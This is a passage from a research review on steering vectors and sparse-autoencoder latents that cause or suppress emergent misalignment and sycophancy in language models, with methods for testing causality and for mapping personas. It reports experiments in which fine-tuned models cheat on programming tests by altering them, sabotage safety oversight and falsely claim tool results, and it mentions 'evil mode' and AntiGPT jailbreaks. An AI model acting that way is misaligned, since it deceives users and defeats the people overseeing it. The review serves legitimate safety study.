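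OpenAI reports that subtracting latent #10 almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Arditi and Chen removed ten relevant latents at once from a single layer in each of Llama and Qwen. Misaligned answers became much rarer but did not disappear, so some of the misalignment must reach the output by another route.

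In Gemma 3 27B, Vetter and colleagues found a latent similar to the toxic persona latent. It is active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned while keeping incoherence within 10%, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice had reached at most 35%. In Qwen, the best latent reached only 16%, less than any of the three fine-tuned versions. The 62% in Gemma came from strong steering, which may have pushed the model much further along the latent's direction than fine-tuning did.

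### Different latents produce different misbehaviour

Models with similar misalignment rates can misbehave in different ways, so Wang and colleagues also tested their models on a larger set of 179 prompts, grouped by type of bad behaviour. They recorded a rate for each type and call the set of rates a misalignment profile.

Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its factual accuracy, while steering with the sarcasm latent (#31) did. So the latents don't just measure a single quantity of misalignment with different amounts of noise.

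The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways. The model trained on insecure code was more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. For the bad advice, Wang and colleagues wrote two answers to each question, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. To a question about nosebleeds after the sauna, the obvious version recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtle version recommends a daily aspirin to thin the blood. Models trained on the subtle errors were less likely to recommend crimes or give absurd answers than models trained on the obvious ones.

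The latents offer a partial explanation. Obviously wrong data tended to activate #31 (satire) and #55 (sarcasm in fiction), while subtly wrong data tended to activate #249 (understatement). Steering with #55 also had a stronger effect on absurd answers than steering with any of the other nine latents. So #55 was more active in the models that gave more absurd answers. Wang and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, and they ran the comparison with one random seed per dataset.

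No fine-tuned model's profile matched that of any single latent. This is evidence against the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which training selects one stored character for the model to play. The result fits better with a mixture of several characters or tones, in proportions that depend on the training data. A direct test would be to steer the original model with several latents at once, in the proportions found in a fine-tuned model, and check whether this reproduces the fine-tuned model's profile.

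A search for a different kind of misbehaviour also found different latents. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests that check the code. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it had become more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety oversight when that helped with its goal. Among the 100 latents whose activation rose most on these new tests, one for deception was the second most effective at producing false claims about tools, and one for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at producing sabotage of oversight. The toxic persona latent increased sabotage but not false claims about tools. The list of ten latents in the table therefore depends on the prompts used to find them.

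### Latents that fall

Fine-tuning also lowers the activation of some latents, and the search can include those. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) took the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice and added each one back to the misaligned models, again at a strength of 0.4. These latents have negative ranks, so #-1 is the one that fell most.

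Several of these latents made the misaligned models behave well again. Most of the ten that worked best are active on answers in question-and-answer text or on explanations and advice, which fits the usual behaviour of a helpful chat model. The ten also include latents for sad news and for legal and financial jargon, which fit it less well.

Latent #-1 was the most effective. With it, misalignment and incoherence were both below 1% in every misaligned model tested, whereas each of the other nine latents made the models less coherent. On web text, #-1 is most active on instructional writing whose tone reminded the researcher of ChatGPT. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other latent is as active on that token. When the model answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as the user, #-1 was more active in the assistant's answers,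 and only eight latents had a larger difference in that direction. OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

The evidence connects the latent with the assistant's role more firmly than with good character. Steering in the positive direction produced clear, neutral, practical advice, and steering in the negative direction produced creative and whimsical writing, which isn't malicious. Saying that the experiment restored the latent is also a slight overstatement, because it used one fixed steering strength for every latent instead of matching the amount lost. If fine-tuning reduced the latent's average strength from 3 to 1, adding 2 would restore it, but adding 10 would make the model a more emphatic assistant than it ever was.

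Many of the latents that best repaired misaligned models did little harm when subtracted from the original GPT-4o, which mostly kept behaving well. By contrast, adding the toxic persona or sarcasm latent made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made a misaligned model behave better. OpenAI proposes that the misaligned persona latents actively drive bad behaviour, while the assistant latents hold it back. On this account, subtracting the assistant latents from the original model changes little because nothing in it is driving bad behaviour.

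Part of the asymmetry may have more mundane explanations. The researcher picked the protective latents because they repaired misaligned models best, so we should expect them to do worse on some other task. This can't fully explain the asymmetry, because the driver latents were selected in a similar way, for producing misalignment, and still worked in the opposite direction. Another possible explanation is that subtracting a latent can do more than switch it off. Once its strength reaches zero, further subtraction moves the activations somewhere that the latent's label no longer describes.

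Vetter and colleagues' results support half of the proposal. The researchers added a single suppressed latent back to models trained on bad medical advice. In Llama, a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut the misalignment rate from 23% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%. Protective latents therefore seem to exist in other model families, and they needn't be about the assistant. The results for latents that cause misalignment were less consistent. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that was best at causing misalignment failed to repair the fine-tuned models across all three subjects. A latent that can cause misalignment apparently isn't always what causes it in a given model.

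OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If so, a drop in the assistant latent's activation would be a general sign that a model has left its default persona, whether or not the new one is worse. The experiments don't test this, because all the fine-tuned models in them were misaligned.

### Ranking by attribution

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. This avoids two problems with comparing activations between models. The latents that change most may not be the ones that affect the answer, and the comparison requires a second, closely related model that behaves well.

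Take a prompt and a misaligned answer C that the model actually gave. Let L be the log-loss of that answer, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a higher L means a less likely answer. A latent with direction d contributed to C if taking it away would raise L. To take it away at one token, one can replace the activation's projection onto d with the average projection over many other prompts. The exact effect is

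ΔL = L(projection replaced by its average) − L(projection as it was).

Computing this exactly would mean running the model again for each of the two million latents. Attribution replaces it with a first-order approximation. Let a be the activation at the token, ā the average activation, and g the gradient of L, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of the activation changes. Then g · d is the rate at which the loss changes along the latent's direction, and the replacement moves the projection by (ā − a) · d. Multiplying the two gives

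ΔL ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

One backward pass through the model yields g, after which each latent costs only a little arithmetic.

Suppose an activation has a projection of 2 onto a latent for malice, and the average is 0.5. If the loss on the misaligned answer falls by 0.3 for each unit along the latent, then g · d = −0.3 and the attribution is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. Without the latent's extra activity, the answer would be about 0.64 times as likely. A latent for bulleted lists could have a far higher projection and still get an attribution of zero, if moving along it didn't affect the answer. A latent that could strongly affect the answer would have a large gradient along it, but it would also get an attribution of zero if it was only at its average level on this prompt. Attribution therefore estimates which latents actually caused the answer.

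Many latents help produce any answer, good or bad. To cancel these out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract each latent's attribution for a good answer to the same prompt. If the good answer's loss rises by 0.1 for each unit along the malice latent, the latent's attribution for that answer is −0.15, and the difference is 0.45 − (−0.15) = 0.6. They average this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers, then rank the latents by it.

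The approximation is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual projection and the average. If a later layer's response has levelled off, small changes in the latent have almost no effect, so the gradient and the attribution are both close to zero, even if removing the latent would change the answer. More compute-intensive versions of the method reduce this error by taking gradients at several points between the two values. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the simple version and checked the results by steering.

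They tried it on two models. One showed emergent misalignment after training on inaccurate health information, and they sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from it. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they sampled 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers from it. For each model, they steered with the 100 latents that had the largest difference in attribution and the 100 with the largest difference in activation. More of the latents chosen by attribution could cause or suppress the behaviour, and their average effect was larger than that of the latents chosen by activation.

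This is expected, because attribution selects latents for their estimated effect on the behaviour and a difference in activation doesn't. It is still a practical advantage, and probably a larger one after longer training, which changes many latents unrelated to the problem. The method needs pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompt, so it can't be used on a model that always misbehaves.

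### The "provocative" latent

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both case studies, although agreeing too readily with a user looks very different from wishing humanity harm. Steering with it also produced both behaviours more strongly than steering with any other latent tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, presumably in percentage points.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call one feature "provocative". Its direction, read through the logit lens, is close to tokens such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "EVERYTHING". The web texts that activate it most are long political arguments and emotional public commentary. Steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary answers.

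The provocative latent looks more like a style than a persona. Its texts are all heated, and people with opposite politics and temperaments can write heatedly. Wang and colleagues called latent #10 a persona latent because it seemed to represent a character with a consistent set of traits, and because jailbreaks that assign a character activated it more than other jailbreaks did. If a ranting commentator also counted as a persona, almost any style would, and the word would explain very little. The jailbreak test could help distinguish the two. If the provocative latent is just as active on angry prose with no particular speaker as on prompts that assign an inflammatory character, it represents the style.

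The distinction matters because a single character doesn't easily explain both results. A villain has no particular reason to tell users they are right about everything. A tendency toward excess could produce extreme proposals in one setting and extravagant agreement in the other, though this is a guess about why the latent works. Several of the ten latents in the earlier table, such as those for understatement and scathing reviews, are also easier to describe as tones than as characters. These searches found directions that control dispositions, but only a few of them can reasonably be called personas.

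### An easy case

Wang and colleagues point out that their problem was unusually favourable. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could recognise it easily, it appeared without much sampling, and prompts that elicit it already existed. Someone auditing a new model for unknown faults would have none of these advantages.

To test whether the search needed the 44 test prompts, they ranked the latents again using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, so someone reading through the top 100 would have found them. Two of the ten latents, for conflict in fiction and first-person narrative, fell out of the top 1,000. The steering step still needed the original prompts and grader, because without them there is no way to tell which latents cause the problem.

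The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the model's internals changed little. The old autoencoder therefore still fitted, and misalignment was likely to be one of the largest changes. Longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for the model before and after training. The old autoencoder may also be inadequate from the start. In Llama, Arditi and Chen found considerably fewer relevant latents with an autoencoder trained only on pre-training text than with those also trained on chats, although they aren't confident of this. OpenAI's autoencoder was trained only on pre-training text and worked well, but it had 16 times as many latents and about 200 times as much training data.

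People or language models name latents by reading the texts that activate them most. Vetter and colleagues tested how well these names help find latents that cause misalignment. From the latents that rose most in their four models, they picked 126 whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment, and 25 of these produced it when used for steering. For comparison, they drew latents at random from the same lists in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2. At their best steering strengths, the random latents produced misaligned answers 0.06–0.2% of the time on average, against 2.2–4.6% for the chosen ones. The descriptions are clearly informative, but about four out of five of the chosen latents did not produce misalignment. The method also misses any latent that causes misalignment but has a description that seems harmless.

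A latent's label depends on which texts the person labeling it sees. Arditi and Chen found a latent in Llama that is strongly active on "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, which tell the model to do the opposite of what it normally would, and is also active on ordinary text about opposites and antonyms. Someone who saw only the jailbreaks would call it a rebellious persona. Arditi and Chen describe another Llama latent as active on grandiose and supremacist language, while Vetter and colleagues, using the same autoencoder, label it "Propagandistic Praise".

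## Testing whether a direction causes the behaviour

A latent's name describes the texts on which it is active, and a persona vector records how activations differ between two sets of answers. Neither shows that the model's behaviour depends on the direction. For example, a direction that tracks exclamation marks would probably predict flattery fairly well, but removing it would change the punctuation and leave the flattery in place.

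In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim, using refusal as their example. The weakest is that certain activations correlate with refusals. A stronger claim is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The strongest is about a single answer, for example that a model which complied with a particular harmful request would have refused if its activations had been different. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method had shown.

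Prediction is still useful for choosing which directions to test. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across model families, steering tends to work better when the activations with and without a trait separate more cleanly. In the earlier study of 50 behaviours, the length of a vector did not predict how well steering worked, but separation also depends on how widely the activations scatter around each mean.

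### Steering and ablation as tests

Steering tests whether moving activations along a direction is enough to produce the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the formula

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the average length of activations at that layer, and c is the steering strength. If activations have an average length of 10, a coefficient of 0.4 adds 4 units along the direction, however long v was.

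The activation (5, 0, 8) has a projection of 3 onto the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding 4v gives (7.4, 3.2, 8), with a projection of 7. Subtracting 4v gives (2.6, −3.2, 8), with a projection of −1.

Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to show the trait. For a unit vector v, the formula is

h ← h − (h · v)v

In the example, ablation subtracts 3v and leaves (3.2, −2.4, 8), whose projection onto v is 0. The amount subtracted depends on the activation, so a token with a projection of 1 would lose only 1 unit. Steering with a coefficient of −0.4 would instead subtract 4 units from both tokens.

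If steering along a direction brings out a trait, moving along that direction is sufficient for the trait under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that it is also necessary, since other parts of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour. Ablation sets the projection to zero, which isn't always neutral. If ordinary answers have a projection of 2, ablation pushes them below normal, and the resulting damage could be mistaken for a change in the trait.

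### What a sound test needs

A convincing steering experiment has six features, each of which rules out a different mistake:

1. It steers in both directions. If adding a vector increases flattery, subtracting it should reduce flattery. When both reduce it, the push is probably disturbing the model in some general way.
2. It tries several strengths. One strength may be too weak to reveal a real effect, or so strong that it breaks the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.5 for evil in most of their experiments but had to use 0.2 on early versions of Apertus-8B, which became incoherent at 0.5.
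3. It sets a limit on incoherence, because a broken model can look like an improved one. If a model sides with the user on 84% of two-option questions and steering makes it answer at random, the rate falls to 50%, which looks like a large cut in sycophancy.
4. It compares the vector with random vectors of equal size at the same layer. Otherwise the researcher may credit the direction with an effect that any push would have had. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' controls, random vectors and vectors made from shuffled labels lowered the sycophancy score in eight of ten comparisons. A drop in sycophancy is therefore easier to produce by accident than a rise.
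5. It uses unseen questions, both to test the vector and to test the chosen strength. This guards against a vector that encodes the topics of the extraction questions, and against a strength that happened to suit the test questions.
6. It checks the judge against people or a second judge, so that a scoring error doesn't pass for a change in the model. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a keyword scorer accepted only 9 of 16 factual answers from a model steered against sycophancy. A second review, by an AI system, found the correct fact in all 16, including an answer that plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

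### Ready-made roles against a sycophancy vector

That study, which Kelkar and colleagues published in May 2026, shows why these controls matter. They asked whether reducing sycophancy requires a vector made for the purpose. Their dedicated vector was the difference between activations on sycophantic and honest answers to about 2,000 two-option questions. They compared it with role vectors from a public library released with the work on the Assistant Axis. Each role vector is the model's average activation while playing a character, such as a skeptic, minus its average as the default Assistant. None of the role vectors were made using data about sycophancy.

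The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. Kelkar and colleagues presented the answers to each question in both orders because Gemma 2 27B has a 93% bias towards option A. They used half of the questions to choose each vector's strength and the other half to test the vector at that strength, but 12–15% of the test questions in each run were also used to set the strength in another run.

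Their main measure is the natural logarithm of the sycophantic answer's probability divided by the honest answer's probability. It averaged 1.01 for unsteered Gemma and 3.00 for unsteered Qwen 3 32B. A value of 3 means the sycophantic answer is about 20 times as likely as the honest one. The table shows how steering changed this log ratio and the percentage of sycophantic choices. The random rows give averages over ten vectors at the strength used for the roles.

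| Vector | Gemma: log ratio | Gemma: choices | Qwen: log ratio | Qwen: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

The three roles had, on average, 68% of the dedicated vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen, measured by the log ratio. The Gemma result is solid because every role's effect was at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the average effect of the ten random vectors, whose effects had a standard deviation of 0.15.

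On Qwen, the effects of random vectors varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.91, so the roles lay only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one in six to one in twenty random vectors would do as well as these roles. The dedicated vector did no better, lying about one standard deviation beyond random vectors of the same strength. The 98% figure therefore compares two effects that may both be partly due to general disturbance.

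A vector could also reduce sycophancy by making the model contradict everything. Kelkar and colleagues tested for this on Qwen with eight true and eight false factual claims. When steered towards Skeptic or Judge, the model gave the correct fact all 16 times. With Devil's Advocate, three answers were too unclear to grade. Sixteen claims are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy, but enough to show whether the model was contradicting everything.

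Steering Gemma towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator had little effect on sycophancy, although these conformist roles would be expected to increase it. The log ratio rose by only 0.03 on average and fell slightly for Peacekeeper. The Qwen results are not a real test of this, because steering with Pacifist made the model repeat phrases in a loop and the tuning procedure selected strengths that steered away from the other two roles. The labels of critical roles could also be misleading. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian made Gemma less sycophantic, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them. In Gemma, the vector for Judge was more similar to the vector for Peacekeeper (cosine 0.65) than to those for the two other critical roles.

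### Does sycophancy have its own direction?

The role vectors overlap little with the dedicated vector, with cosines all below 0.17 in absolute value. A push of 2,000 along a role vector, the strength used on Gemma, therefore moves the activation less than 340 units along the dedicated direction. On Gemma, the critical roles' cosines were also zero or positive, so any such movement was towards sycophancy. Unless the later layers respond in a strongly nonlinear way, the roles must reduce agreement through something other than the dedicated direction.

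This is compatible with a dedicated direction for sycophancy. On Gemma, the dedicated vector had the largest effect on the log ratio, about four standard deviations beyond random vectors. But steering with quite different vectors can reduce the same behaviour, so success at reducing agreement is weak evidence that a vector represents sycophancy in particular. A vector that makes the model more argumentative would also reduce agreement. The study didn't include a sycophancy persona vector made with Chen and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show how such a vector would compare.

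Part of the difficulty is that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may have different problems, one agreeing in a way that seeks approval and the other in a way that avoids conflict. If these behaviours have separate causes inside the model, a single direction is unlikely to account for all of them.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether some directions cause the behaviours associated with them. They distinguished sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. If the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, it is genuine. If the model calls the user brilliant, that is praise, whether or not the user's answer is right. The researchers included only questions that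 the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the mean-difference directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The model apparently first represents that it is agreeing and only later distinguishes the two kinds of agreement. The cosine between the praise direction and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

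Steering could change each behaviour with much less effect on the others. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement, the rate of that behaviour changed by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the more affected of the two other behaviours changed by 1.0. Steering for praise was less selective in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where it changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. The effects extended beyond arithmetic to questions that invite common misconceptions, where the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others.

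They also combined the two tests by removing the directions of the other two behaviours before steering. To ablate several directions at once, one collects perpendicular unit vectors that span them as the columns of a matrix U, and computes

h ← h − UUᵀh

which subtracts the activation's component along each column. Steering towards one behaviour still worked selectively after this removal, so its effect didn't depend on overlap with the other two.

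These are good tests of separability, though the main results don't show each behaviour being steered in both directions. The unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim they could recognise, so steering could only raise sycophantic agreement. Genuine agreement was already at its maximum, so steering could only lower it. This matters less here than for the role vectors, because random pushes seem to reduce sycophancy more readily than they increase it. A harder problem is that sycophantic agreement in these data always means stating something false and genuine agreement always means stating something true, so the two directions may partly separate falsehood from truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty and deception open.

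Even if the behaviours are separate, one vector can steer "sycophancy", as earlier researchers found. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with the directions of all the behaviours in the mixture. Suppose agreement lies along (1, 0, 0) and praise along (0, 1, 0). Equal numbers of examples of each would give a vector close to (1, 1, 0), and adding it would increase both. Successful steering would therefore not show that the model has one variable for sycophancy. A developer who subtracted this vector to remove praise would also make the model more reluctant to agree with users who are right. The difference matters in practice because *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work, which a model can do without changing its position on anything.

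### Traits a model shows, can show, or resists

In their audit of July 2026, Zeng and colleagues applied steering to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at the highest strength. They sorted the traits into three groups:

- Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering, and steering added no more than 10 points.
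- Steerable traits scored below 70 without steering, and steering added at least 10 points.
- Intractable traits scored below 70 and gained no more than 10 points, or the researchers could not produce the contrasting answers needed to extract a vector.

Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and 1 intractable one, while gpt-oss had 29 natural, 18 steerable and 6 intractable. All nine traits about carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Exaggeration was the most steerable trait in both. The traits that were hard to steer were mostly close to harmful behaviour or to bad clinical practice.

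The natural traits look much like what developers would want. A psychologist who didn't know the results judged 7 of the 17 clinician traits desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. The ten undesirable traits all scored low without steering.

Zeng and colleagues interpret the groups as a map of what training has encouraged, left dormant or suppressed, but the groups describe default behaviour better than causes. Zeng and colleagues could reproduce 92.5% of the labels for Qwen and 88.5% for gpt-oss using only the unsteered score and whether the model refuses to express the trait on request. A trait that already scores 95 can't gain more than 5 points, so it would count as natural however well its vector worked. Subtracting the vector and checking whether the trait weakens would test it, but the audit didn't test negative strengths systematically.

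They also acknowledge that they used no random or shuffled vectors. Some of the steerable traits might therefore respond to any strong vector, whatever its direction, and exaggeration seems a plausible candidate. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under test. Its scores followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model, but that check doesn't show how it grades its own answers.

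The audit also tests combinations of vectors. Joshi and colleagues argue that if a vector corresponds to a variable the model computes with, interventions on it should combine sensibly with other interventions. For 19 general traits in Qwen, Zeng and colleagues added every pair of vectors at the highest strength. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20. In a destructive pair, both fell by more than 20.

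Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive. All 40 destructive pairs were among the 120 pairs of two steerable traits. The 48 pairs of one natural and one steerable trait were either constructive or dominant, and the three pairs of natural traits were all constructive.

In this model, the vectors often don't act independently when combined. Some of the failures are probably conflicts between traits, since it is hard to be humorous and somber at once. Others may come from steering too strongly, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector about 1.4 times as long as either. Pairing each trait vector with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the collapse comes from size alone. Natural traits may survive in combination because the model would have shown them without any vector.

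### Why successful steering doesn't identify the model's own direction

The role vectors and the dedicated sycophancy vector had similar effects although they were nearly perpendicular. Venkatesh and Kurapath, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. Let o be the model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each logit changes as each entry of the activation changes. For a small push of strength α,

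o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Suppose some other vector w has no effect on the logits, so Jw = 0. Then J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv, so steering with v + w has the same effect as steering with v. Successful steering with v therefore can't show that v is the direction the model uses when it becomes malicious without steering.

The proof requires at least one direction to have no effect at all on the later layers' output, but such a direction may not exist. Llama-3.1-8B has far more possible tokens than the 4,096 entries in an activation, so J could in principle give a nonzero output for every direction. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

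Venkatesh and Kurapath try to show that ignored directions are plentiful by counting the dimensions along which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts. They counted 59 in Llama's middle layer. With one activation per prompt, however, the count could not have exceeded 200. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may also have a strong effect, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown such directions to be the same as ignored ones.

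The steering tests covered five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v changed how strongly the text showed the trait by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But for truthfulness in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved them by another 118. The later layers clearly responded to the perpendicular vector, in ways that a truthfulness classifier doesn't measure.

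Adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did (about 0.7 times as much in Qwen), and the paper treats this as reassuring. But replacement removes v as well as adding a random vector, so the activation moves about 1.4 times as far, which alone would give a ratio of about 0.7. The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the theorem does. Many vectors produce the same trait score, even if they don't produce the same text. That is still a serious problem for inferring the model's own direction from trait scores.

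Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering vector as a control handle, a way to change the model's behaviour. The vector might mix several concepts or push activations to values that never occur in normal use. They therefore ask for further evidence that it corresponds to something the model uses in its computation, such as effects that carry over to other kinds of text and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

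A defender of persona vectors can reply that the theorem leaves undetermined only the part of the vector that doesn't affect the output. All the equivalent vectors have the same Jv, so they change the output in the same way. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, steering identifies a class of vectors instead of a single one, and a developer who wants to control malice can use any vector in that class.

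To find out what the model uses, researchers can also look at how activations vary when nobody intervenes. Ablation depends on this variation, so it can distinguish vectors that no steering experiment could. Suppose again that evil and good answers differ by (2, 0, 2) and that the later layers ignore the second entry, so that (2, 0, 2) and (2, 5, 2) steer identically. Ablating (2, 0, 2) removes the whole difference between evil and good answers. Ablating (2, 5, 2) leaves a difference of about (1.5, −1.2, 1.5), so three quarters of the original difference remains in the two entries that the later layers use.

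There is therefore reasonably good evidence that a model uses a direction if the projection onto it rises when the unsteered model shows the trait, removing the direction weakens the trait, and adding it brings the trait out, all on new kinds of prompts. The conclusion may still hold for only one version of the model. For instance, removing GPT-4o's toxic persona latent weakened the trait after training on insecure code but not after training on bad legal information.

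## Mapping the range of personas and counting its dimensions

Each persona vector describes one trait, so collecting many of them doesn't show whether a few directions could describe many traits. To find out, researchers have a model play hundreds of characters, compute a vector for each, and count the directions needed to describe how those vectors differ.

### How to count dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one, which leaves only the differences among the characters. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors' projections vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Dividing a component's variance by the total variance gives the share it explains.

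Suppose the vectors for a set of characters vary along three components, with variances of 8, 1 and 1. The first component accounts for 8/10, or 80%, of the total variance. One way to count dimensions is to count the components needed to reach a chosen share of that total. Here one component is enough for 70%, but 90% takes two and 95% takes all three.

The participation ratio needs no threshold. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances, then

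PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

In the example, this is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66, or about 1.5. For a set of 15 survey answers, the ratio is close to 1 if all the answers move together and close to 15 if the variance is spread evenly across 15 components, as *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains.

The two counts can differ widely. If one component has a variance of 50 and fifty others have a variance of 1 each, it takes 21 components to reach 70% of the total variance, but the participation ratio is only about 3.9. The ratio squares the variances, so the large ones dominate it, whereas reaching the threshold requires many of the small ones. Counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure. The ratio is convenient for comparing the same personas in two versions of a model, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*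 (2026) does before and after fine-tuning on insecure code.

PCA is better suited to mapping the range of personas than to extracting a single trait from individual texts, which it does poorly. Here, each vector is an average over many answers to the same questions, which removes most of the variation in topic before the analysis starts.

### A map of 275 roles

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues published a map of this kind in *The Assistant Axis*, covering three open-weight chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write a list of 275 roles, from gamers and lawyers to oracles and hive minds. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. To capture the default Assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses with either no system prompt or one that told the model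 to be itself.

A judge model sorted the responses by how fully the tested model had entered the role. In some, it played the character fully and never mentioned being an AI. In others, it took on some of the character's attributes but still identified as an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for these two kinds separately and kept each average based on at least ten responses, so one role could contribute two vectors. They then ran PCA on the vectors from the middle layer and repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant", in place of roles.

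| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance among roles | Components for 70% of the variance among traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These numbers are small compared with the more than 200 components it would take to reach 70% if the same number of vectors pointed in random directions. Nobody has explained why Llama needs 19 components, nearly five times as many as Gemma's 4.

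The first component is much the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues measured each role's cosine similarity with the first component in each model, then correlated these loadings across roles for each pair of models. Every correlation was above 0.92. They compared loadings because the models have separate activation spaces, so the directions themselves can't be compared. Bards, ghosts and leviathans are at one end of the component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other.

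Agreement between the models falls quickly after the first component. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as swarms, to individuals, such as teenagers, and the two models' loadings correlate at 0.89. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles, such as bartender, to systematic ones, such as theorist. By the third component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama falls to 0.56, and Gemma's component barely resembles either. The names for these later components come from reading lists of roles, and Lu and colleagues say that steering experiments would be needed to understand the components better.

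On the first and largest component, the default Assistant is only 3% of the way in from one end of the range. On each of the next nine, it is between 27% and 50% of the way in. We would expect some of this, since every role prompt asks the model to be something other than its default, but that wouldn't explain why the Assistant is extreme on the largest component and ordinary on the others. These role vectors seem to differ mainly in their distance from the Assistant.

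### Two meanings of "low-dimensional"

The table supports the claim that a few components describe most of the differences among the role vectors, but a few numbers do not describe most of what a model is doing.

Lu and colleagues used 18,777 Assistant responses to real user messages to measure how much of the variation in activations during ordinary use lies within persona space. The persona components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. The rest probably carries information about the content and syntax of the response.

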